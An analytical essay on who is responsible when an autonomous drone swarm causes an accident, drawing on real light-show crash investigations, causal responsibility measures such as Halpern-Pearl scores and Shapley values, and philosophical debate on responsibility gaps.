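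Learned software makes this harder still. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development. That should help with frequent updates, but not with a swarm that adjusts its own settings in flight, because no adviser could review each change. Reviewers of such a swarm would have to approve a range for every setting and have a monitor enforce it.

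European rules require civilian operators to apply again after a significant change to the operation or to the precautions in its authorisation. Replacing three of the valley drones' cameras with the more common model would leave no drone able to see through the glare, even though it might look like routine maintenance.

### Does the group need its own safety case?

The argument for certifying each drone with a monitor is mostly practical. Authorities already know how to assess an aircraft, and a monitor is simple enough to check thoroughly. The approval would also remain valid if the swarm's size changed. This reasoning is sound for hazards such as speeding or, under the conditions of Horaira's proof, collisions between drones.

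Requiring a separate safety case for the group has drawbacks, because there is little evidence from outdoor flights to put in one and a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. After an RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people preparing the case assumed the aircraft was already safe.

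But the group can fail while every drone and monitor works as certified, as the valley swarm did by counting. Monitors can even cause group failures. Under the rules of Giacomossi and colleagues, interference with satellite positioning over the valley would make all ten drones land at once, on whatever was below them. If the radio network failed, all ten would head for base together. Giacomossi and colleagues anticipated this second case and gave each drone its own height for the trip home, which makes sense only when considering the whole swarm.

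Certified drones with monitors seem to be enough for limits that each drone can check alone or against one neighbour, provided the measurements are sound. Once drones pool their readings, share out tasks or react to a common fault, the group needs a safety case too. It could follow the swarm-level process in AERoS and need not be long. For the valley, it would specify the permitted number of drones, the quorum, the longest tolerable message delay and the maximum number of cameras of one model (five, if the quorum is six). Any change outside those limits would reopen the approval.

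The integrator is the natural firm to write it, because the integrator chose the mix of cameras and could ask the rule designer about the quorum and the camera maker about glare. The integrator's signature would give one firm the job of putting those answers together before take-off, though it would not settle who pays after an accident.

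## Can a swarm's failure be traced to particular drones and people?

After the collision in the valley, investigators would have to work out which choices made before take-off mattered and what each drone contributed. The best-known investigations of large drone groups concern scripted light shows.

### Three light shows

On 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones launched for a show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour ended up in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the loss to wind. As the drones moved out over the harbour, the wind reached 18.5 metres per second (m/s), above the manufacturer's limit of 8 m/s.

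The ground station had estimated these speeds from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed them on its screen. The pilot had started recording the screen 50 minutes before launch, so investigators could copy the figures at five-second intervals. The drones' logs supported the same explanation. They showed motors running at full throttle, drones tilting by up to 53 degrees, and as many as 397 drones reporting at once that they were out of position. Cameras around the harbour had also filmed flags standing straight out.

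The ATSB also considered sabotage. False satellite signals would have made the ground station's map show the drones in the wrong places, but the map matched the camera footage. There was no sign of a hijacker, since every recorded command came from the pilot or from a drone's own fail-safe program. A hijacker who gave the drones new positions to fly to would probably not have triggered "out of position" errors.

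A recording from the laptop's microphone helped investigators trace the crew's decisions. Shortly before launch, the pilot pointed out that they had measured the wind only at ground level. The operator's wind plan gave them the option of sending up one drone to test the wind at show height, but nobody did so. Neither pilot knew that the ground station displayed wind speed, and the software gave no alarm. The displayed speed first exceeded the limit more than half a minute before the drones left the launch area, and the pilot said they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed. The ATSB listed these as contributing factors but did not say how much each contributed.

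At a show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The operator reviewed the logs and found that the whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the safety boundary too close to the audience. The crew had set that boundary at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

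The Orlando operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their memory cards to the NTSB's laboratory. The board did not visit the scene, so its preliminary account relies heavily on the pilot and the operator. In Melbourne, the drones' manufacturer analysed the logs and also stated in its report that testing the wind was the pilot's job. In both cases, a company with an interest in the outcome supplied or interpreted much of the data, so outside evidence such as the Melbourne camera footage is especially valuable.

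The cause of the third accident is less clear. At Sydney's Vivid festival on 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down, 83 of them in the harbour. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (2026) reports that the operator, Skymagic, blamed outside interference. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) mentions radio interference specifically. The ATSB (2026) classed the accident partly as a data-link event. It planned to examine video, telemetry and interviews, and expected to finish in the last quarter of the year.

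Interference is harder to establish than wind. It may leave only lost messages and poor position readings, which a faulty receiver could also produce. A recording of the radio band made during the show would help to distinguish interference from a faulty receiver.

### What changes without a script

A drone can be "out of position" only if it has a planned position. In Melbourne, a drone reported this error when it was more than 0.8 metres from its scripted position. In a decentralised swarm, investigators would first have to work out where each drone should have gone by applying its rule to the readings and messages it had at that moment.

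Tracing a failure could mean checking a great many messages. If ten drones each broadcast eleven times a second, as the Budapest quadcopters did, they have 990 chances a second to receive a message from another drone, or nearly 600,000 in ten minutes. Some of those messages get lost, so two neighbours may act on different information. Hijacking would also be harder to rule out, because a false instruction could look like an ordinary message from a neighbour.

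The order in which drones fail is also less informative in a decentralised swarm. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) quotes a witness in Sydney who saw "cascading failures". Show drones normally don't react to one another, so a cascade among them suggests collisions or a shared cause that reached some drones later than others. Drones in a decentralised swarm do react to one another, so one drone's response to a fault could also trigger a response in the next.

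Missing logs also matter more in the valley than they did in Melbourne. The Melbourne operator could download logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, 73 at most, but these were enough because the same wind was pushing all the drones. In the valley, the drone that hit the helicopter might be destroyed along with its log. If each of the other nine drones had an independent 60 per cent chance of receiving that drone's "clear" report, the chance that none received it is about 1 in 3,800. The report would therefore almost certainly survive in another drone's log, but the image it was based on would be lost.

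### What the drones need to record

To reconstruct a group decision, investigators need records of the drones' inputs and exchanges as well as their flight paths:

| Record | What it would help to establish in the valley |
|---|---|
| Readings, including the original images | Whether glare hid the helicopter or the software missed a visible one |
| Messages, logged by both sender and receiver | Which "clear" reports each drone counted |
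| The time of each event | Whether the seventh report arrived before the drones started across |
| Software version and any random numbers it used | Which program made the decisions, and how to repeat them |
| Human settings and orders, with names and times | Who set the quorum at six and who ordered the launch |

The logged times are useful only if the drones' clocks agree. If two reports are 50 milliseconds apart and the clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, they may appear in the wrong order in the logs. A message can also appear to arrive before it was sent.

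The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an opinion piece by Burak Oktenli on military swarms, would add the probability the software gave to each finding, the evidence behind it, and whether the finding changed back and forth before settling. In the valley example, the probability could distinguish a camera program that was 51 per cent sure the sector was clear from one that was 99 per cent sure, even if both reported only "clear".

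Saving the data itself is also safer than saving a recording of the screen. In Melbourne, an open status window covered the map on the pilot's screen, so the recording did not show where the drones went after they left the launch area. The ATSB could not count how many drones had each type of error either, because the drones did not all fit on the screen at once.

A log cannot show who made a decision if the swarm's design did not require anyone to make it. Oktenli argues that the composition rule determines, long before the flight, where human judgement will come in. In the valley, nobody had to confirm that a sector was empty, so the flight records would not identify a person who had confirmed it. Investigators would have to check the design records to find out who chose the count of six.

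### Replaying the flight

With good records, investigators can replay the flight in simulation. They load the recorded software into ten simulated drones, feed each one the readings and messages that its real counterpart logged, and compare its actions with those in the log. If simulated drone 4 turns left where the real one turned right, the log is incomplete or the software is not the version that flew. Once the actions match, investigators can change one detail, for example by withholding drone 4's "clear" report, and rerun the simulation.

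Rerunning the failure with something changed may require more data than the logs contain. If the change sends the drones somewhere they never flew, there are no sensor readings from there, and a simulator has to generate them. That simulator can omit the same conditions, such as glare, that simulators used before an accident omit.

Random choices cause a subtler problem when replaying a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on AI agents built on language models, points out that restarting from a changed step also redoes every later random choice. An irrelevant early step can then seem to affect the outcome because a later choice that did matter came out differently. The route planner on DARPA's CCAST drones was partly random, so replaying one of its flights could mislead in the same way. Engineers can avoid this by logging the random numbers and reusing them, but that doesn't reproduce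 gusts of wind.

Investigators also need to separate errors that a drone made from errors it received. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) does this for groups of language-model agents. If a step had valid inputs but a wrong output, the error started there. Otherwise, the method looks for the cause in earlier steps. In the valley, the method would trace the three sighted drones' crossing to the false reports they received, and those reports to the seven blinded cameras. It could easily stop there, because counting to six worked as intended and so was not an error in any step.

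### A perfect record of false readings

A log can be complete, consistent and safe from tampering, yet describe conditions that did not exist. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who slowly distorts what a swarm perceives over several weeks. The drones' records would still agree with one another, and their probabilities would look orderly. In the valley, if the drones logged only "clear" or nothing, their records would show seven reports, a correct count and a crossing that followed the rule, whereas the saved images would at least show the glare.

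Images do not help with every kind of false reading. If all ten drones shared a satellite-position error, every log would still be plausible and consistent with the others. Investigators could discover the error only by comparing the logs with a source outside the swarm, such as radar, the helicopter's own track or a camera on the ground.

### Which reports caused the crossing?

Suppose the records are complete and true. Investigators can begin with the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation. For each of the seven "clear" reports, they ask whether the group would have crossed without it. It would have, because the other six were enough to meet the quorum. By this test no single report caused the crossing, although the seven together did.

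Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with such cases. The original version lets an analyst change some other facts, called a contingency, before applying the but-for test. If drone 1 had stayed silent, drone 2's report would have been decisive, so that report is an actual cause of the crossing. The definition limits which contingencies count so that not everything becomes a cause. In a later version, any two of the seven reports together form a cause, and each report is part of one.

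Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. Let $k$ be the fewest other changes needed to make a choice decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

and a choice that is not a cause at all scores 0. In the valley, one other drone would have had to stay silent before any given report became decisive. So $k$ is 1 and each of the seven reports scores 1/2. If all ten drones had reported "clear", four others would have had to stay silent, and each report would score 1/5. With exactly six reports, every one would score 1.

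*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the same results for elections. Each voter scores 1 in a 6–5 victory but only 1/6 in an 11–0 victory. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), people seem to judge such cases roughly this way. The seven drones' scores add up to 3.5, so the scores are not shares of a whole.

Each drone's score also falls as more drones make the same mistake. If the integrator had fitted the faulty camera to all ten drones, the swarm would have been more dangerous, but each drone's score would have dropped from 1/2 to 1/5. This could matter if engineers use such scores in training. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents weigh a goal such as a shorter travel time against a penalty for their responsibility for a collision. If the penalty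 were proportional to Chockler and Halpern's score, a drone would be penalised less for joining a large mistaken majority than a narrow one.

### Dividing the crossing into shares

The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint gain or cost, does add up to a whole. For participant $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

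Here $v(S)$ is 1 if the choices in $S$ are enough to send the group across and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds the choices one at a time, in every possible order, and finds the fraction of orders in which each choice changes the result from 0 to 1. With seven reports and a quorum of six, a report changes the result only when exactly five others came before it. There are six ways to choose those five from the other six reports, each with a weight of 1/42, so every report gets 6/42, or 1/7.

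Replaying the flight with one report changed at a time would have given each drone a score of zero. The same method overcounts responsibility when a failure requires two errors together, because correcting either one prevents the failure. Each error then seems fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value to divide the responsibility in such cases.

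### Adding the people

So far the calculation covers only the drones. If the rule designer had set the quorum at eight, seven reports would not have been enough. If the integrator had chosen a camera that works in low sun, the seven drones would not have sent false reports. If the operator had not launched the swarm, the crossing would not have happened. Any one of these changes alone would have prevented it, so the designer, integrator and operator each score 1.

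For the Shapley value, the group now contains ten choices: the three human ones and the seven reports. The drones cross only if all three human choices and at least six reports are in place. A human choice is the last one needed in 8/15 of all possible orders, so each of the three gets 8/45. The seven reports share the remaining 7/15.

| Choice | Other changes needed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
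|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the quorum at six instead of eight | 0 | 1 | 8/45 (18%) |
| Fitting a camera that fails in low sun | 0 | 1 | 8/45 (18%) |
| Launching the swarm | 0 | 1 | 8/45 (18%) |
| Each "clear" report | 1 | 1/2 | 1/15 (7%) |

The scores point investigators towards the people, which seems right, since a report is only what a drone's program produced from a washed-out image. But the scores depend on how the analyst lists the choices. The integrator scores 1 for a single decision to buy seven cameras. If the integrator had decided separately for each drone, one better camera would still have left six false reports, so each decision would score only 1/2. Yet the same firm would have fitted the same cameras.

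The Shapley value also changes when the list gets longer. Suppose the approving authority could have refused permission, and the analyst adds its approval as a fourth human choice. Each human share then falls from about 18 to about 15 per cent, although the accident is the same. These percentages are therefore a poor basis for dividing compensation unless the parties first agree on the list.

### When one choice leads to another

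In the valley calculation, the drones report at the same time and then cross. More often, drones react to one another repeatedly, so changing one action changes what the others do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the analysis to such sequences. In this kind of decision process, several agents act step by step, each using only its own partial information. To test an alternative, the analyst changes one action, keeps all the random events the same, and lets every agent respond according to its policy.

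Suppose drone 3 swerves into a neighbour's path and they collide. If it had flown straight, its rule would have made it swerve one second later, with the same result. Preventing the collision would require changing both the actual swerve and the hypothetical later one, so under the but-for test the two are a joint cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the later swerve would have been a response to a different situation. They count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it as it actually had. They therefore treat the later swerve as a contingency rather than as part of the cause.

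The scoring still has a problem, because a drone with a worse rule can get a lower responsibility score. Chockler and Halpern's method gives drone 3 a score of 1/2, because the analyst had to change two of its actions. If its rule would have made it swerve only once, it would score 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own hypothetical mistakes out of the count, so drone 3 scores 1 in both cases.

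They find another fault in Halpern and Pearl's later definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, so an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. If the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, the victim would have lived. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice of the water as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

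Their own score averages over all the ways in which the outcome could have been different:

$$d_i=\frac{\sum_c b_c\,m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c}$$

For each cause $c$ and its contingency, $m_c$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions in the cause, and $k_c$ is the total number of changed actions, excluding the agent's own actions in the contingency. The analyst chooses the weights $b_c$. In the valley, silencing any two of the seven drones would have prevented the crossing, which gives 21 possible pairs. Each drone is in six of these pairs and makes up half of each. With equal weights, its score is $(6\times\tfrac12)/21$, or 1/7, the same as the Shapley value for the drones alone.

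### The card-game experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two bid cards for a prize in each round, and the team with the higher total wins it. They gave one team's players fixed rules and examined games that this team failed to win, looking for the smallest changes to its moves that would have produced a win. They studied 250 games of four to eight rounds.

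Even in a simple five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, the researchers found 19 distinct combinations of causes, alternative moves and contingencies. One player got most of the responsibility when their scoring method counted only the distinct causes, but most of it shifted to the other player as they took more of the alternative moves and contingencies into account.

In six-round games, the team made 12 moves. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted two or more moves as parts of a cause that were only contingencies by the researchers' standard. The but-for test miscounted three or more moves in this way. Correcting such problems changed the two players' scores by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method. The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not that people would find the corrected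 scores fairer.

Applying the method to a real flight would be difficult. The researchers searched exhaustively through alternatives with at most four changes, and assumed they knew every player's rule and every random event. Ten drones that each act once a second for ten minutes take 6,000 actions. There are about 54 trillion ways to choose four of those actions, even before considering what each drone might have done instead. Investigators would have to narrow the search to a few suspicious moments, and the result would depend on which moments they picked.

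### How much depends on the causal model?

Two models can fit all the same test data and still give different answers about what would have happened. Suppose the operator can choose between two exposure settings for all the cameras, and tests show that with either setting they miss an aircraft half the time. In one model, both settings fail in the same kinds of light, so if the cameras missed the helicopter on the first setting, they would also have missed it on the second, and the operator's choice of setting scores 0. In the other model, each setting fails exactly when the other works, so the cameras would have detected the helicopter on the second setting, and the choice scores 1.

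Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use a type of model that rules out some implausible alternatives. For the cameras, a better remedy would be to test both settings in the same light, which investigators could do after the accident if they could recreate the conditions.

A small difference in timing can have a similar effect. Suppose the drones started across as soon as the sixth report arrived, and the seventh arrived a moment later. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* discusses a similar case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, so Billy's throw is not a cause and scores 0. The seventh report scores 0 for the same reason. Each of the first six scores 1 if the model lets the analyst assume that the late report would still have gone uncounted, and 1/2 if it does not. A clock error of a tenth of a second could therefore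 determine whether a drone scores 1 or 0.

The analyst also has to choose which event to explain. The scores in the table are for the crossing. The drone that hit the helicopter may have been one of the three with working cameras. If no other drone would have hit the helicopter had that one stayed behind, its movement scores 1 for the collision, even though its own reading was correct and it crossed only because of the count.

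A single figure such as 1/2 depends on many modelling choices, so it is less useful than the reasoning behind it. Investigators can publish the choices they made, the alternatives they considered and the scores under several reasonable models. A finding that the quorum was decisive in all of these models would be much stronger than a precise percentage from one.

### Why a causal share is not blame

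The missing person also scores 1 for the accident, because nobody would have launched the swarm if that person had not got lost. So does the helicopter's pilot, for flying in that sector. Neither seems to have done anything wrong. The score measures how much an outcome depended on a choice and leaves out what the person knew, what their job required and whether the alternative was reasonable.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* illustrates this with a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10 because none of them knows who has the live bullet.

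An operator who knew that the helicopter was in the next sector and that glare would blind seven cameras would have a degree of blame of 1 for the crossing. An operator who believed that each camera failed independently, one time in ten, would expect a mistaken crossing about once in 6,800 attempts, which gives a degree of blame of about 0.00015. But this calculation ignores how the operator came to hold those beliefs, so an operator who never asked about the cameras gets the same low score as one who asked and received a false answer.

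## Is anyone morally to blame when every drone followed its rule?

An operator who never asked about the cameras seems more to blame than one who asked and got a false answer, even if both thought the risk equally small. Blame depends on what people ought to have found out as well as on what they knew. But some philosophers argue that nobody can find out enough about an autonomous machine, so it may do serious harm for which nobody is to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes it as a mismatch between strong intuitions about how much responsibility someone should bear and the lesser amount that the leading theories can assign to anyone.

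### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
- With an autonomous machine, the people who made it and the people who use it have too little of both.
- The machine itself cannot be to blame.
- Therefore, when the machine does harm, nobody is to blame.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines which learn take away the control that blame requires. Normally a manual describes how a device will behave, and the user accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error and leaves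 an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and could not have prevented all such errors, because the system learns by making them.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the machine has learned so much that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon takes the risk that it hits the wrong target, as when firing artillery. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer, whose orders did not determine the choice. He also argues that blaming the machine makes no sense unless it could be punished, which would require it to be able to suffer.

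Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions of their own but cannot fully answer for them. He also holds that a killing in war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for it, and he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

### What a swarm adds

The valley drones do not learn, and anyone could read their rule in a minute. On Matthias's account, the people who wrote and loaded it kept their control. A swarm's behaviour can still be hard to foresee, because it depends on how the drones interact and on parts from several manufacturers. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, notes a further worry that interactions between several military swarms could produce unpredictable events and escalate a conflict.

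*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers usually treat an emergent property as a bug, whereas swarm designers want emergence. Emergence makes a swarm harder to predict, but it also weakens the designers' excuse, because they chose a method that they knew could produce surprises.

A swarm may also have no moment of decision. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons for dropping its bombs, so one can ask whether the machine or the commander made the decision. In the valley, no drone considered whether entering the sector was wise. The sixth "clear" report set off the crossing, but only because five others had already arrived. The last human decisions before the crossing were to launch the swarm, perhaps an hour earlier, and to set the quorum, perhaps a year earlier.

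### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described an older difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody did anything wrong, a typical case of many hands involves several people who each did part of the wrong, and the difficulty is to work out who did how much.

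In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that many of the excuses given in such cases fail. Suppose seven technicians each fitted one of the seven cameras, knowing it failed in low sun. Each could point out that the other six cameras would have sent the swarm across anyway. If that excused one technician, it would excuse all seven, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts each technician's act as a cause, much as Halpern and Pearl do.

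Ignorance often fails as an excuse too. Thompson holds that executives can be blamed for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the valley's rule designer, integrator and operator have no excuse, because each could have learned of the danger by asking a few questions. If the camera maker knew about the glare and kept quiet, it probably deserves the most blame.

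Thompson admits that this does not fully solve the problem, because the harm may be far out of proportion to the individual mistakes. If the helicopter's crew died, blaming people only for failing to ask a few questions would seem far too little.

In another version of the accident, nobody was careless. The camera maker printed a warning about glare. The integrator read it and fitted a different camera to three drones, which was normal practice. The designer learned that the swarm carried two camera models and set a quorum of more than half the drones. Between them, the firms knew enough to predict the failure, but no firm had the job of combining that knowledge.

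Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, would not call this a responsibility gap, because he reserves the term for cases in which the machine's autonomy is why nobody is responsible. Here nobody is responsible because of how the firms divided the work. Divided work seems the likelier danger with swarms, since it can cause this problem even when the drones follow a rule as simple as counting to six. Requiring the integrator to write a safety case for the whole swarm would give one firm the job of combining what all the firms know.

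### An accident that nobody could have foreseen

A proper test of the argument for a gap requires a stranger accident in the valley. Suppose the ten cameras come from several makers and all work well in low sun. The drones hover in a line at the edge of the next sector, in thin mist, with their lights flashing. The scattered light from all ten hides the helicopter from every camera, although the lights of a single drone would not. Nobody has seen this effect before, and no test that anyone had reason to run would have revealed it. All ten drones report "clear" and cross, and one hits the helicopter.

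Königs argues that there is no responsibility gap where someone was careless or malicious. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame for the harm it causes, however unpredictable the vehicle is. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when one occurs. The accident in the mist might meet this challenge, but the original valley accident does not, because people failed to ask obvious questions.

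But it might also be an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that these happen without any learning machine. For example, a technician on Earth might lose a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. If ten careful pilots had steered the drones using the same cameras, they might have made the same mistake in the mist, and few people would call that a responsibility gap. The drones' autonomy matters only if a person in their place would have noticed something wrong.

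### Blame for the launch

One reply to the gap argument is that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine are to blame for what it does. Sparrow's comparison with artillery supports this reply for most present swarms, which are unpredictable but do not choose anything in his sense. In the original accident, the operator knew that a helicopter was in the valley and could have checked with its pilot by radio before each crossing.

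In the mist, the operator knew only that swarms sometimes do unexpected things. That is not enough to blame the operator if the risk was worth taking. Suppose the swarm raised the missing person's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent, and the chance of hitting an aircraft was one in 100,000. Launching it was then the right decision, and the collision does not change that. But if a radio call would have reduced the risk and taken almost no effort, not making it was careless in either version of the accident, because people can guard against a failure without knowing what will cause it.

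Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the debate should be about control. They define a "control gap" as the difference between the control an agent has and the control it morally should have. In the valley, nobody had to approve a crossing into a sector where people might be flying. This was a defect before any drone took off, and would have been one even without the accident.

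An approval button might not have given the operator real control, though. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who must decide whether to fire based on a computer's analysis of who is friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the analysis is wrong. An operator who saw only "seven of ten report clear" would probably have approved the crossing. The operator would also have needed information from outside the swarm, such as the helicopter's position.

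### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the swarm does. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could give this kind of "blank check" for an autonomous weapon's actions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead looks to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among its members.

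An advance promise makes it less unfair to demand an explanation, a resignation or compensation from the person who made it, but it does not make that person guilty. If a director of the integrator signed such a promise and then did everything possible to make the swarm safe, the accident in the mist would still not be the director's fault. Thompson also warns that officials may "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, and an open-ended promise would encourage this.

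More specific promises work better. Thompson proposes naming people to monitor how an organisation is set up and to change it, or recommend changes, before something goes wrong. These people should be independent and well informed, but those who know most about an organisation are often close friends of those who run it. In the valley case, the firms could have named one engineer to check whether drones with a shared weakness could outvote the rest. If nobody had then done the check, that engineer would clearly have been to blame for the original accident. In the mist case, the engineer would have done the job properly and would owe only an account of it.

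### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe such an account even for a harm they could not have foreseen, if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Porter and colleagues hold that people owe their reasons only if they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. The parents can demand to know what happened and what care he took.

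This fits the accident in the mist well. The rule designer, the integrator and the operator all contributed to it, and all had a duty to prevent collisions. Each therefore owes the crew or their families an explanation, and none can avoid giving one by blaming the others. Kiener concludes that such accidents leave an "abundance" of responsibility rather than a gap.

The conclusion depends on what one means by responsibility, and someone who wanted a guilty party would still not have one. Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is even answerable, because the accident did not result from his judgement, and Kiener accepts that the argument is not conclusive. Having many answerable people also brings back the many-hands problem in a practical form, since a family could receive a dozen sincere explanations, none of which covers how the swarm behaved as a group.

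### Blaming a company, or the swarm

An organisation might also be to blame. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List draws on a theory he developed with Philip Pettit, which holds that a company can be an agent distinct from its members. On this theory, an agent needs something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and an ability to act on the two together. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a single agent with goals, and List takes the success of these explanations as a reason to think the firm really is an agent.

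This helps if the missing knowledge was inside one company. Suppose the integrator's test team knew about the glare and its software team knew about the quorum, but the two teams never spoke. The company could be to blame for keeping them apart, even if neither team did anything unusual. It helps less when the knowledge is split among three separate firms, because together they do not form an agent. It also does not help in the mist case, where a careful company is as blameless as a careful engineer. Thompson adds that if only the organisation takes the blame, its careless members escape blame along with the careful ones.

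The valley swarm has only a weak claim to be a group agent. List argues that coordination alone is not enough, since workers on strike act together but remain separate agents. The swarm has a count that resembles a belief and a search task that resembles a goal, and it can act by flying. But the count of six fully explains the crossing, so saying that the swarm "believed" the sector was empty adds nothing. A swarm that revised its plans and replaced lost members might be easier to predict as one agent looking for a person than as ten separate programs, which would give it a better claim.

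Even so, the swarm would be a long way from deserving blame. List holds that being a moral agent requires more than being an agent with goals, and only tentatively suggests that some artificial systems might qualify. Sparrow's objection about punishment applies to ten drones as much as to one. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of how it came to have those capacities. Unlike a company, a swarm also has no human members who can feel the effects of a fine or public condemnation and change what it does. Blaming the swarm would therefore mostly take attention away from the people who built it.

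### Does a gap matter?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Königs allows that they may exist, but considers them fairly harmless. The usual fear is that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. He replies that carelessness always deserves blame, so a gap can protect only those who were careful. His reply seems right for the accident in the mist.

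Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument about war. Whether an attack spares civilians, limits side effects and uses the least harmful means depends on what the weapon does, not on whether anyone is to blame afterwards. Sparrow holds that killing people when no one is responsible for their deaths treats the enemy like vermin. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by using whichever weapon kills fewer civilians.

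His reassurance is weakest where several firms have divided the work, a problem he deliberately sets aside. A firm that volunteers to combine everyone's knowledge takes on a duty it could fail to meet, while a firm that stays within its own task can truthfully say it met all its duties. Without an outside requirement, each firm therefore has a reason not to volunteer.

### A board with power over the swarm

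Winfield and colleagues, writing in a Royal Society journal, propose such requirements. Their framework adds six processes to ordinary engineering: consulting the people affected, assessing ethical risks, letting human operators monitor and intervene, logging data, investigating accidents, and reusing or recycling the robots when they are retired. They build on ten questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert. Seven of these concern the swarm as a whole, including whether there is a way to analyse its failures and whether its emergent behaviour could hurt anyone.

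Engineers and outsiders assess the risks together before the design and again after testing, and the outsiders can reject the whole idea at the start. Once the swarm is flying, a governance board oversees it. The board includes representatives of the people affected, the leader of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who chairs it. It has direct access to the swarm's data and can order changes to how the swarm operates. It supervises closely during a probationary period, less closely once surprises become rare, and closely again after a serious accident. An independent team investigates the accident, and the swarm stays grounded until the operator has carried out the team's recommendations.

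In the valley, whoever did the first risk assessment could have considered the glare and the quorum together. The board might also have caught the problem later, if the logs showed seven drones reporting "clear" from washed-out images on an evening when the next sector happened to be empty. But it would have had to look for this, and the paper might have discouraged it from doing so. Winfield and colleagues repeat the claim that a decentralised swarm has no common-mode failure point, but the seven cameras had one, since the same glare could wash out all their images. They also say that the swarm's robustness comes "for free", despite contrary evidence from Winfield's own experiment with Bjerknes.

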